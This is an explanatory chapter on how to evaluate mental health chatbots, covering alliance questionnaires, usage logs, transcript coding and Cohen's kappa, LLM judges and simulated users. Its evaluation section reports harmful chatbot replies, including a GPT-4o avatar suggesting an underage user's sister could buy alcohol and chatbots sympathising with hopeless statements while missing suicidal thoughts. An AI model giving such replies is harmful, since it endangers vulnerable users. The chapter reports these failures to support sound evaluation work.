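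Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, give "The program and I respect each other" as an example of the awkward sentences that result. They warn that such items may prompt people to treat a program as human, or to assume an emotional connection that isn't there. Their example is almost identical to the statement Wysa's users agreed with most. Those users may have meant that they respected Wysa and that its replies were polite.

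The items on goals and tasks suit a chatbot better than the bond items do. A student can judge whether an exercise gave her a new way of looking at her problem, regardless of who or what suggested it. "We collaborate on setting goals" is harder to answer, because in many scripted chatbots the developers chose the goals in advance. Leaving out the four bond items would lower Wysa's average from 3.64 to about 3.48.

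How researchers collect the answers can also affect them. In Beatty and colleagues' study, Wysa itself asked users the questions during a conversation. Many people would find it hard to tell someone that they do not feel liked by them, and they may show some of the same politeness to a chatbot. The counselling service should therefore use a separate form.

### Questionnaires made for apps

| Instrument | What users rate | Score | Main weakness |
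|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR with the name changed | 12 statements on goals, tasks and bond | 1 to 5 | Some statements assume that the chatbot has attitudes |
| Digital Working Alliance Inventory (D-WAI) | Six statements, two each on goals, tasks and bond | 6 to 42 | Too few statements for separate scores on each part |
| Mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) | 25 statements on bond, partnership, confidence, openness and client initiative | 1 to 7 | Long, and its cut-off for a strong alliance is hard to interpret |
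| eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory (ETAI) | Statements on goals, tasks and bond, and on three aspects specific to digital programs | One score for each subscale | The supporting evidence comes largely from its developers |

**The D-WAI** is the quickest measure. People rate six statements about "the app" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the evaluator adds up the answers. A student who gives 6 to both bond statements, 4 to both goals statements and 3 to both tasks statements scores 26 out of 42. Evaluators should state which end of their scale means agreement, because one published description reverses the scale, so that low scores mean a strong alliance.

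*Engagement With Meditation Apps* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports D-WAI results from 536 recent users of apps such as Headspace and Calm. Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 for all six statements, 0.77 for goals, 0.68 for bond and only 0.40 for tasks. For a two-statement scale like tasks, an alpha of 0.40 means the answers correlate at about 0.25, so people who agreed with one statement were only slightly more likely to agree with the other. The service could reasonably use the D-WAI total, but it should not use the tasks score to decide whether students accept the exercises, which is often what a developer most needs to know.

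**The mARM** takes longer to complete than the WAI but covers things the WAI leaves out, including openness (how freely people feel they can disclose) and client initiative (how far they take the lead). Both are relevant to chatbots, since many people tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person. Researchers often call an average of 5 or more a strong alliance and an average of about 4 a moderate one. But 4 is the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing, so someone with no opinion about any of the statements would be classed as having a moderate alliance.

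**The ETAI** departs furthest from the original model. It includes a digital version of Bordin's three parts and adds three subscales. Sense of relatedness measures how connected users feel to a human-like figure, to the program or to its community. Application-induced accountability measures how responsible the program makes them feel for keeping up the work. Perceived emotional investment measures how much their goals matter to them emotionally, including the fear of disappointing themselves or the program. A depressed student may keep using a chatbot for fear of letting it down, but a counselling service should not count that fear as a success.

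Ashur and colleagues tested these ideas on a seven-module automated training program for parents. They asked parents general questions about its benefits, without mentioning a relationship. Of the 64 parents who gave usable written answers, 51 described something related to tasks, 37 described a sense of relatedness, 7 described goals and none mentioned a bond. In interviews, some parents said they felt connected to real people, either the team behind the program or the presenter in its videos. The program did not hold conversations, so the result may not carry over to chatbots, but it does show that a program can be useful without users forming a bond they think worth mentioning.

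### Scores from four chatbots

Studies of four chatbots have used the WAI-SR at different times and with different kinds of users.

| Chatbot | Who answered | When | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wysa | 1,205 new users with symptoms of anxiety or depression | Within five days of installing it | 3.64 |
| Woebot | Adults who had chosen to use it | Within five days of first using it | 3.36 |
| Clare | The whole group of early users | Three to five days after first using it | 3.76 |
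| Clare | 53 users who stayed for four weeks | Three to five days after first using it, then at week four | 3.20, then 3.40 |
| Pat | 54 parents who were also attending a therapist's group | Week four | 4.10 |

In December 2021, Beatty and colleagues, some of whom worked for Wysa, invited 67,215 new users of the chatbot to take a survey. The results cover 1,205 people, fewer than 2% of those invited, though an unknown number of the others would not have had enough symptoms to qualify. Only 226 answered again three days later. Their average alliance score was 3.75, which was not significantly different from the first survey. Beatty and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that alliance improved over time. The people who answered twice may have liked Wysa more from the start than those who answered once.

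The researchers also searched conversations for words that might show a bond. They found 212 users expressing gratitude, 87 treating Wysa as a person and 15 complaining that it misunderstood or repeated itself. They chose the conversations by keyword, so these numbers do not measure how common such feelings are. One user wrote, "You're the only person that helps me and listens to my problems." The researchers count this as evidence of bonding, but a clinician might worry about how isolated that user was.

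**Woebot.** *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) compared alliance scores from adults who started using Woebot between November 2019 and August 2020 with published scores for face-to-face therapy, group CBT and other digital programs. The study was retrospective and measured each user's alliance only once, so it could not follow how the alliance developed. All five researchers worked for the company that made Woebot.

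Clare is an LLM chatbot that people can text or telephone. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), of the Charité hospital in Berlin, followed its users for eight weeks. The company that owned Clare had no access to the research data. Of 348 people who actively used Clare, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 met those for the eight-week analysis, a loss of 94% by week eight.

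Among the 53 participants, the average WAI-SR score rose from 3.20 to 3.40, but the confidence interval for the change (−0.01 to 0.42) just includes zero. The 21 who stayed longest started lower, at 2.91, and reached 3.34 by week eight. Their average mARM score at that point was 4.96, just below the cut-off for a strong alliance, while their WAI-SR bond score of 3.61 was above the 3.45 that some researchers call high. Whether the same group is classed as having a strong alliance therefore depends on the questionnaire and the cut-off.

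People who felt a weaker alliance with Clare were more likely to stay, the opposite of what one might expect. The whole group averaged 3.76 in the first few days and those who stayed averaged 3.20, so those who left must have averaged higher. Perhaps those who left had given Clare little thought and rated it generously, while those who stayed had thought harder about its faults. The comparison should also be treated with caution because the published description of the participants is inconsistent. It lists 18 people with only a middle-school education at sign-up, but 46 in the smaller group that remained a few days later.

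People who sent Clare more messages tended to rate the alliance lower, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.36. The average number of calls fell from 1.77 in the first week to 0.40 in the fourth, while alliance scores held steady or rose slightly.

**Pat** is an LLM chatbot for parents of children with difficult behaviour. *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents* (Mostovoy, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) studied 88 caregivers in Argentina and Paraguay who used Pat between sessions of a therapist-led online group. The average alliance rating was 4.10 at weeks four and eight and 4.04 at week twelve. Few caregivers answered all three times, so these averages do not show that individual parents' ratings were stable.

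The therapists assigned modules on Pat, reviewed how parents used it and discussed the modules in the group, so parents may well have given Pat some of the credit due to a good therapist. Mostovoy and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that combining people and AI can produce a stronger alliance than either alone. Their study cannot support that suggestion because it had no group that used only Pat or had only a therapist.

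### Do these scores match human therapy?

Darcy and colleagues put "human-level bonds" in their title, and Beatty and colleagues call Wysa's scores comparable to those from face-to-face therapy. Wysa's bond score of 3.98 was close to published scores of 4.00 for 88 outpatients seeing a therapist and 3.80 for 26 people in group CBT.

The comparison uses only the bond score, which was Wysa's best result. Wysa's total score of 3.64 is a little below the figure of about 3.8 that Mostovoy and colleagues quote for human therapy. Some of the human figures are also very imprecise. One, an average bond score of 3.60, comes from 24 patients with depression and has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.2 to 4.0. Both a mediocre chatbot and an excellent one could score within that range. Beatty and colleagues did not test any of these differences statistically.

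The people being compared also differ. Someone who dislikes an app can delete it within minutes and never see the questionnaire, whereas a patient who has waited months for a therapist may put up with a poor match for several sessions. Wysa's users answered within five days of installing the app, when it was still new to them and little had gone wrong. The outpatients had already had multiple sessions, enough time for a therapist to disappoint them or recover from a mistake.

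Developers choose which comparisons to publish, so their involvement is a reason for caution. But their involvement alone does not explain the high scores, because the Charité researchers found an even higher early average for Clare.

Comparing averages across studies can also rank chatbots in the wrong order. Wysa's published average is higher than Woebot's. But when 26 students tried both in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers classified 17 as describing at least a slight bond with Woebot and only 9 with Wysa. The number describing a clear bond was eight for each chatbot. The sample is too small to settle which chatbot people bond with more, but it has the advantage that the same people judged both.

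A fair test would randomly assign people to a chatbot or a therapist and measure alliance in both groups after the same number of weeks. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how small a difference would count as equal, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and each group has 100 people, the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.22 points. If differences smaller than, say, 0.3 points counted as equal, such a trial could show that the groups were equal only if their averages were very close.

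Equal scores for a chatbot and a therapist might not mean equal alliances. A person who expects little from an app may give it a 4 for remembering her name, and give a therapist a 4 for helping her through a bereavement. Statisticians can check whether the questionnaire items measure the same thing in chatbot users and therapy patients, for example by testing whether answers to "respect each other" correlate with the same other answers in both groups. The studies of Wysa, Clare and Pat did not do this.

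### Why some people bond and others do not

Xu and colleagues' study helps explain the scores. Their 26 participants, all university students in New Zealand, used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. They took screenshots of moments that affected them emotionally and discussed them in weekly interviews. At the time, both chatbots relied mainly on scripts. Woebot usually chose the topic and offered set replies to tap, while Wysa waited for users to type what was on their minds.

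The researchers classed ten students as describing a clear or slight bond with only one chatbot, eight with both and eight with neither. Students with a clear bond might compare the chatbot to a friend or a coach, while those with none might call it "just a tool". The slight bonds were fragile, but one student said she had "kind of missed" Woebot after she stopped using it.

A feature that helped one student bond with a chatbot could prevent another from doing so. Some students liked Woebot's habit of leading the conversation, especially when they were low or had nothing particular to say. Another student felt "very disregarded" because it kept her on a subject she did not want to discuss. Wysa let people type whatever they wanted, but this frustrated one student who did not want to start the conversation and had little to share. Several students wanted to lead on some days and follow on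 others.

Students also felt closer to a chatbot when it recalled something they had said, suggested an exercise that worked or seemed to care. A single exchange could break these bonds. Hoping for comfort, one student told Wysa that he was in a bad mood, but it "just sent me a bunch of hotlines". Another had felt close to Wysa until something reminded him that its developer needed good ratings in the app store.

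These accounts can help explain a low alliance score. A student who wants to choose the topic will probably give the goals items low ratings, and one who keeps getting the same reply to "How are you?" may do the same for the bond items. An average across all students would hide both complaints, and changing the chatbot to satisfy one group might annoy the other.

Xu and colleagues conclude that people's ability to bond with a chatbot did not strictly depend on their well-being. Seven of the 12 students with low well-being (58%) described some bond, compared with 11 of the 14 others (79%). With so few students, the true gap could be large or nonexistent. The students came from psychology and computer science courses. The researchers excluded eight of the original 34 participants, who had withdrawn or not completed a well-being questionnaire. Some of those eight may have been among the people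 who found the chatbots least appealing.

### Whether an alliance with a chatbot exists

Some researchers doubt that any of these scores measure an alliance. Tong and colleagues argue that a bond must be mutual and draws on the life experience of both parties. An app has no life experience and nothing to give back, so they prefer to describe a user's "connection" with it. *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* (Taylor, D'Alfonso and colleagues, 2025) summarises their argument.

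Taylor and colleagues reply that the bond in human therapy is lopsided too. Therapists use professional techniques to build it and keep most of their lives private. Some kinds of therapy also involve a much closer bond than others, so Taylor and colleagues place bonds on a spectrum, with room for apps at one end.

The reply weakens the argument about the bond, but it doesn't address goals. A therapist who agrees to help a student sit her exams has made a commitment. He can notice that she has stopped revising and object if she decides to starve herself until results day, and he can be held to account by a professional body if he neglects her. A chatbot can store her goal and mention it again, but it has no stake in whether she reaches it. On this view, the chatbot can't agree on a goal with her because it has no goal of its own. Its company does have a stake, but often in her continued use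 of the product, which may not be what she needs.

Whether Bordin's concept of the alliance can apply to chatbots depends largely on what he meant by a change agent. Paap and colleagues take it to be a professional helper, which would exclude software. Taylor and colleagues point out that he did not confine the alliance to therapy, and suggest that it might extend to apps. Bordin was not writing about chatbots in his 1979 article, so its wording can hardly settle the question.

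*Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, 12 of them on AI chatbots. The reviewers found work on goals in 16 studies, on tasks in 8 and on the bond in 12, and concluded that a digital alliance has the same three parts as a human one. But they had already sorted the studies under those three headings, so they were likely to find all three. None of the studies followed people over the long term.

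Another problem with their definition is that it includes how much people use the program and whatever helps or hinders the results. An evaluator who adopted it could not test whether a good alliance makes people keep using a chatbot, because continued use would already be part of the alliance. It is better to define alliance narrowly and measure use separately, especially since the two went in opposite directions among Clare's users.

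Taylor and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had used STOP, an app for paranoia. The interviews show that people can describe a relationship with an app even when it does not converse. STOP's users read short stories, fill in missing words and answer questions that encourage a less threatening interpretation. Some people in the trial had a dummy version without the helpful content, and the interviewers did not know who had used which version.

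Several interviewees nevertheless called the app friendly or said it had a personality. One felt "a bit of a loss" when the trial ended, and some wanted a goodbye message. Others said it was an object and could not challenge them as a therapist had. People felt more allied with the app when its purpose matched their own hopes and they could see progress, even though they had never agreed on a goal with it. Several liked not having to deal with a person. One liked having time to wonder whether a thought was paranoid, because with a person he would have been busy disagreeing.

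The interviewers had asked directly about connecting with the app, using questions based on Bordin's model. Ashur and colleagues did not ask the 64 parents in their study about a relationship, and none of them mentioned a bond in writing. The programs and users differed, but the contrast suggests that questions about a bond can draw out, or even create, some of the feelings they are meant to measure.

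The most defensible view is that the user's side of an alliance exists and that a questionnaire can measure it. Users come to trust a chatbot, believe it is helping them towards their goals and have confidence in its exercises, and these beliefs may affect what they do. The scores are not evidence of anything on the chatbot's side. A therapist would normally notice when a client has given up on a goal, for example, so an evaluator has to check separately whether the chatbot or a member of staff detects this.

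### Alliance in the invented trial

The counselling service should use the full WAI-SR, because it needs to know about goals and tasks as well as the bond, and the D-WAI has too few items for that. It should publish the average scores for goals, tasks and bond along with the total. With 100 students and a standard deviation of 0.8, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.16 points.

Timing matters as much as the choice of questionnaire. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy with human therapists, recommends reporting early alliance scores and found that researchers often measured alliance in the second or third week. By then, students in the trial will have tried several exercises, but few will have improved so much that relief affects their answers. The service should repeat the questionnaire at week eight and, as with the usability scores, compare the same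 students' answers.

The e-book group can also answer some of the items, since a book can give a student new ways of looking at her problem. Malouin-Lachance and colleagues cite a trial in which university students reported a stronger alliance with a chatbot than with self-help reading (d = 0.83). If the service gives both groups the four items on tasks and the e-book scores as high as the chatbot, talking to the chatbot has probably added little to students' confidence in the CBT exercises.

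A few students should also explain their answers aloud. If most say they rated "the chatbot respects me" highly because it was never rude, the service should describe the result as politeness rather than a bond.

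## Reading what users and chatbots do

Users can overlook a chatbot's mistakes, as the smokers in He and colleagues' study did, and so can professionals. In *Intelligent virtual agents in psychotherapy*, Rolvien, Kruse and colleagues (2026) had two psychotherapists play users who asked a GPT-4o avatar about suicide, alcohol and drugs. Both reported that the avatar had given them no risky information. Two other psychotherapists then rated its replies and found critical faults in 7 of 24 conversations. In one, the avatar told a user who claimed to be underage that an 18-year-old sister could buy the alcohol.

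So the counselling service in the invented trial should supplement its questionnaires with its usage logs, which show when and how much each student used the chatbot, and its transcripts of what the students and the chatbot wrote.

### What usage logs count

| Measure | What it counts | A high figure may be good because | It may be bad because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | Days on which a student sends at least one message | The student finds the chatbot useful | She cannot get through a day without it |
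| Retention | The share of starters who still use it in a given week | The chatbot keeps helping | Nobody has recovered enough to stop |
| Turns | Messages in a conversation | The student is absorbed | She keeps repeating herself because it misunderstands |
| Message length | Words in each message | She is confiding in it | She is going over the same worry again |
| Exercises finished | CBT exercises completed | She is practising new skills | She is tapping through to reach the end |

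Low usage figures are just as ambiguous. Suppose two students stop using the chatbot in week three. Their logs look the same, but one has sat her exams and is sleeping well again, while the other described a panic attack and got a breathing exercise that she had already said made her worse.

Some measures also depend on how developers built the chatbot. In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. One led users through the stages of a self-help therapy, one had the same material without enforced stages, and one had no therapy material. Over eight days, the staged chatbot sent each person about 21 messages averaging 230 characters, which was about a quarter less text in total than the chatbot without therapy material, which sent about 10 messages averaging 635 characters.

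Users' ratings of empathy and trust did not differ clearly between the three chatbots, though groups of about 22 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Conversations with the staged chatbot had many more turns, but much of that large gap came from its short messages, so turn counts alone would overstate how much more engaging it was.

### A year of use

The longest record of this kind comes from Ash, Slingshot AI's therapy chatbot. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to 12 months. An updated version of the paper covers use up to September 2026. Three of the five researchers work or have worked for the company, and the other two have financial ties to it.

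| Period | Participants who held at least one session |
|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 2 | 99% |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | 86% |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | 72% |
| Weeks 7 to 10 | 54% |
| Weeks 11 to 26 | 42% |
| Weeks 27 to 52 | 35% |

This table makes retention look better than it was. The study included only people who had answered at least one follow-up questionnaire, so someone who tried Ash once and deleted it would probably not appear. The periods also get longer. To count as active, a participant needed one session in a two-week period at the start, but only one in a 26-week period by the end.

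Averages can be misleading too. In the first six weeks, participants sent an average of 82 messages a week, but the median was 51, because some people wrote a great deal. In the second half of the year, the median was zero and the average was 14. That was slightly more than the average of 12 in the preceding months, even though the share of people using Ash had fallen from 62% to 35%. Among active users alone, the average rose from about 20 messages a week to about 40. The people who remained may have been getting the most from Ash, or they may have come to depend on it.

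Depression scores fell considerably over ten weeks (d = 0.93), but the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of this Ash caused. Hull and colleagues grouped participants by how their symptoms and social functioning changed, and classed 57% as non-responders, 37% as improving and 6% as improving rapidly. In the two improving groups, people who used Ash more in a given fortnight also improved more in that fortnight. This is weak evidence that using Ash causes improvement, because the researchers had already used improvement to form the groups, and people who start to feel better may have more energy to talk to a chatbot.

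The counselling service can make its logs more informative by collecting symptom scores from everyone, including students who stopped in the first week. It could then tell which of the students who stopped had recovered and which had not. The messages it already plans to send to students who stop would help explain the difference.

### Coding transcripts

Coding a transcript means recording, by written rules, whether certain things happen in it. If 100 students average ten conversations each, the service will have 1,000 transcripts, too many to read closely. A random sample would over-represent the heaviest users, so the service could instead select one early and one late conversation from each student.

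Studying rare events requires a much larger sample. Ash's software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed the person to suitable help each time. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed crises and found none. But the sessions nobody checked could still plausibly contain about 17 missed crises, which would be nearly a fifth of all crises.

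Next, the service needs a codebook, which defines each code and gives examples of what counts and what does not. For the code "challenges a mistaken belief", "What makes you think your tutor hates you?" might count, but "I'm sorry you feel that way" might not. Two coders practise on spare transcripts and revise any definition they interpret differently. Then they code a fresh set without consulting each other or knowing whether the students got better. They should calculate their agreement before they discuss disagreements.

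Suppose that both coders read the same 100 transcripts and decide whether the chatbot challenged a mistaken belief in each.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 40 | 10 |
| **Coder A: no** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.80. But they would sometimes agree by luck. Each coder says yes to half the transcripts, so by chance both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of them and both would say no to another 0.25. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the greatest possible improvement:

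kappa = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With 100 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval here is roughly 0.44 to 0.76.

When a code is rare, kappa can be low even though coders agree on most transcripts. Suppose that two coders check 100 transcripts for hints of suicidal thoughts. Both say yes to 2, both say no to 90, and they disagree on 4 in each direction. They agree on 92%, but each says no so often that chance alone would produce about 89% agreement, so kappa is only 0.29. *CQA-Eval* (2025), a study of how to evaluate medical answers, uses Randolph's kappa as its preferred measure of agreement among experts. This version assumes that chance would spread the answers evenly over the categories, and it gives 0.84 for the same transcripts. The service should publish the four counts so that readers can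 interpret either figure. Here, the counts show that the coders agreed on only 2 of the 10 transcripts in which at least one of them saw a hint, and agreement on those transcripts matters most for safety.

Expert raters can disagree. In the study of the GPT-4o avatar, the two psychotherapists who rated its replies gave the same score in only 13 of 60 comparisons (21.7%), close to the 20% expected if both had chosen at random from five options. Judging by the number of ratings, each therapist may have read different runs of the same scenarios, so some of the disagreement may have come from changes in the avatar's replies. Either way, averaging the scores would hide how much they depended on the rater.

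### Scoring sessions as if a therapist had led them

Trainers of CBT therapists have long scored recorded sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. A rater scores 11 skills from 0 to 6, and a total of 40 out of 66 is the usual threshold for competence. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to an LLM chatbot and compared the results with 18 earlier studies of human therapists.

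*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 65 university students with problems such as worry, perfectionism or fear of giving presentations each had one 30-minute session with a chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and signalled when the chatbot should move from getting acquainted to examining the problem, trying a technique and closing. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts.

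The chatbot reached 40 points in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists, a small difference (d = −0.30). The difference was close to zero (d = −0.08) when the chatbot was compared with only the six human studies of high methodological quality. The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as expressing empathy and working collaboratively, but worse on finding the beliefs behind a problem, guiding students to their own insights and fitting techniques to the person. For example, a chatbot with this last weakness might sympathise with a student who fears fainting during a presentation and another who fears boring everyone, but give them both the same exercise.

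Several features of the study could have raised or lowered the scores. The raters knew they were reading a chatbot's words, and the scale is meant for recordings in which raters can hear a therapist's tone. The human therapists had also treated different clients, some of whom probably had harder problems.

An earlier comparison, *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), found almost the reverse. Psychologists judged LLM counsellors better than human peer counsellors at following CBT procedures but worse at collaboration and empathy. The human counsellors used small talk, spoke about themselves and drew on a shared culture. The two studies used different chatbots and different human comparison groups, so neither pattern is a fixed trait of LLMs, and the service would have to score its own chatbot's sessions.

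It would also have to check agreement on each skill separately. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed CBT practitioners scored simulated sessions on the same 11 skills. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for pacing but only 0.35 for applying CBT techniques and 0.23 for guiding clients to their own discoveries. Huang and colleagues dropped the last two skills from their automatic scoring, which made the scores more consistent but removed the kind of skill on which Herbener and colleagues found their chatbot weakest.

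### Empathy classifiers

Reading transcripts is slow, so researchers have trained classifiers to do some of it. A classifier is a program that learns from examples labelled by people and then labels new text. One widely used kind is trained to detect three signs of empathy in a reply. Emotional reactions express warmth or concern, interpretations show an understanding of what the person feels, and explorations are questions about feelings the person has not mentioned.

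*Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (Wang, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) compared such a classifier with users' judgements. Problem-solving therapy teaches people to define a practical problem and work through possible solutions. Twenty-eight caregivers each talked to four versions of the chatbot for about five minutes and rated each version from 0 to 2 on three questions matching the classifier's categories.

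| Category | What users rated | Users' averages for the four versions | Classifier's averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth and care | 1.57 to 1.79 | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Interpretations | How accurately it reflected their feelings | 1.68 to 1.89 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Explorations | Help with exploring unexpressed feelings | 1.46 to 1.77 | 0.74 to 1.24 |

Users rated the chatbot near the top of the scale for interpreting their feelings, but the classifier found almost no interpretation. One caregiver felt understood when the chatbot said that caring for a relative can leave someone always "on the clock". The classifier may have missed such remarks because it had learned to recognise more formulaic phrases. It also scored the chatbot's responses, whereas users rated the whole conversation, and one perceptive remark may be enough to make a person feel understood.

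The classifier and the users also ranked the versions differently. Users gave the version based on the open model Llama 3 the highest score for exploration, but the classifier gave it the lowest. The classifier's published totals obscure this disagreement because they only repeat its scores for emotional reactions. Adding up the three categories puts the Llama version last, at 1.56, although users gave it their highest total. None of the differences between users' ratings that Wang and colleagues tested was statistically significant, so these rankings are poor evidence for choosing a version, but they are much better evidence that a classifier's score cannot substitute for a measure of perceived empathy.

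Classifiers can do better at recognising techniques. Hull and colleagues had an LLM list ten kinds of therapeutic technique from Ash's transcripts, then trained classifiers to find them in stretches of at least six turns. Three psychologists checked 55 excerpts. A majority agreed with the classifier on 52, but all three agreed with it on only 31. Ash offered empathic validation in 97% of the stretches and exercises for calming strong emotions in 6%. Because validation was nearly always present, counting it could hardly explain why some users improved and others did not.

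### LLM judges

An LLM judge reads a conversation and scoring instructions, then returns a score for each quality. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four such judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. For each of 1,000 messages about mental health, the judges and experts scored ten replies, one from a person and nine from different LLMs, from 1 to 5 on seven qualities.

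All four judges overrated empathy by about 0.6 to 0.8 points, but they were much better at ranking the LLMs. Suppose experts give three chatbots 2, 3 and 4 for empathy and a judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judge has the order right, so its consistency is perfect, but its absolute agreement is poor. For empathy, the judges' consistency was between 0.84 and 0.91, and their absolute agreement was between 0.29 and 0.50. A service that required an average score of at least 4 from a judge could therefore approve a chatbot that its clinicians would reject.

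Badawi and colleagues calculated these figures from each LLM's average over all conversations, so the figures do not show that a judge can pick out a single unfeeling reply. Consistency for safety ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. Part of the reason may be that the experts gave every LLM an average safety score of at least 4.46, which left little difference between the LLMs to rank.

Judges agree more closely with clinicians when the questions are narrow. VERA-MH tests how chatbots respond to simulated users who may be at risk of suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that, in an early version of the test, the judge labelled 88% of chatbot behaviour "Best Practice", while clinicians gave that label to 46%. Clinicians called 7% "Actively Damaging", a label the judge never used. The developers then narrowed the questions and arranged them in a fixed order. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports chance-corrected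 agreement of at least 0.77 between judges and clinicians, about the same as among clinicians.

Better agreement did not remove every bias. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested the revised questions and found that, in the most common disagreement, clinicians rated a reply as best practice while the judge rated it as having high potential for harm. The judge now erred by being too strict rather than too lenient, which is safer but may lead developers to change good replies. Its ratings were almost perfectly consistent when repeated (0.98), so running it again would not have exposed the problem.

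LLMs also judge empathy more reliably when the questions are clear. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found LLM judges generally reliable on the aspects of empathy where experts agreed, which tended to be clear, observable behaviours. The LLMs were also more reliable than people hired online for the same task. For real therapy sessions, *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.66 between LLM and human ratings of qualities such as empathy and rapport. That is high enough to study patterns across thousands of sessions, but too low to judge a single session.

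LLM judges agree less closely with users. Suh and colleagues' judge only roughly reproduced the ratings of the people in the conversations. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), people choosing between two conversations were more likely to prefer the one with the higher LLM score when the gap between the scores was larger. When the gap was one point, they chose it 51% of the time, which is close to chance. If a chatbot update raises a judge's score only slightly, users may therefore not notice a difference.

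Users and judges can also disagree when chatbots differ widely in expressed empathy. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested exercise-coaching chatbots, including one designed to be unempathetic. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored that version clearly lower for expressed empathy across 237 conversations, yet some users rated it the most empathetic. Their ratings may still be valid, since some people may want brisk replies from an exercise coach.

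The counselling service could use an LLM judge to search all its transcripts for specific events, such as a student mentioning self-harm, after checking the judge against human coders on transcripts from its own chatbot. People should still read everything the judge flags and a random sample of the rest.

### Simulated users

LLMs can also simulate the user, as in the tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues. This spares patients from dangerous replies and, as Huang and colleagues point out, avoids the practical difficulty of testing on real patients at scale.

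*EmoAgent* (2025) builds each simulated patient from a diagram that CBT therapists use to map a client's beliefs and habits of thought. The patient takes psychological tests before and after talking to a chatbot character. Symptoms worsened in 34% of the simulations, according to *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026), a study of how such conversations go wrong.

The researchers' own simulated users have numerical levels of distress, trust and willingness to confide, which change after each reply. At every turn, the program can make the user escalate, resist, seek validation or reveal a crisis, among other moves. It uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore many possible continuations, returning most often to those that have led to failures. A second model then labels the failures.

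Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source mental health chatbots that had given suitable crisis resources in response to 85% to 92% of single, direct messages about suicide. They found 67 distinct ways in which longer conversations failed. All three chatbots missed suicidal thoughts that emerged indirectly over several turns. The most common failure was a "validation spiral", in which the chatbot kept sympathising with increasingly hopeless statements without offering another view or a way of coping. When a simulated user saw no point in continuing, one chatbot replied, "That exhaustion is valid", which would score well on most empathy scales.

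The count of 67 is a poor guide to how often real users meet such failures, because the program was designed to find them. With the same computing budget, random exploration found only 29. When checked against human coding, the detector missed about a quarter of crisis failures, and about a fifth of the crisis failures it reported were false alarms. But three mental health practitioners who read 12 of the failed conversations found the validation spirals concerning, which supports using the method to discover problems.

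Simulated users may be unrealistic in ways that are hard to see in a single transcript. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) gave simulated users the same tasks as real people from about 1,000 conversations in 16 fields, and found that the simulated users could make chatbots look better than they were. In TherapyGym, a check of 40 dialogues matched every simulated patient to the correct one of ten profiles. This shows that the simulated patients followed their profiles, but real patients may forget what they said, change the subject or give up after two messages.

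A simulated user cannot report an experience either. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, asks how often problems such as poor sleep or loss of appetite have bothered someone over the past two weeks. An LLM playing a patient has not experienced these problems, so it gives the answer that seems likely for its character. Its score may rise because hopeless characters in its training text tend to get worse. EmoAgent's 34% is therefore a reason to examine those conversations, but not a basis for predicting that a third of real users will deteriorate. Simulated users' scores on PETS or the WAI-SR have the same limitation.

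### Consent and privacy

Many studies use invented conversations, partly because therapy transcripts are so private. Badawi and colleagues searched for public counselling data based on real clients and found only three suitable collections, one of which ChatGPT had partly reworded.

The service should ask students separately for permission to read their transcripts, so that they can refuse this and still take part in the trial. In the Ash study, 286 of 299 participants allowed the researchers to code their conversations. So few refusals are unlikely to change the results much, but if a third of students refused, the remaining transcripts might leave out the most sensitive problems. In the consent form, the service should tell students who will read their conversations, how long it will keep them and how to have them deleted.

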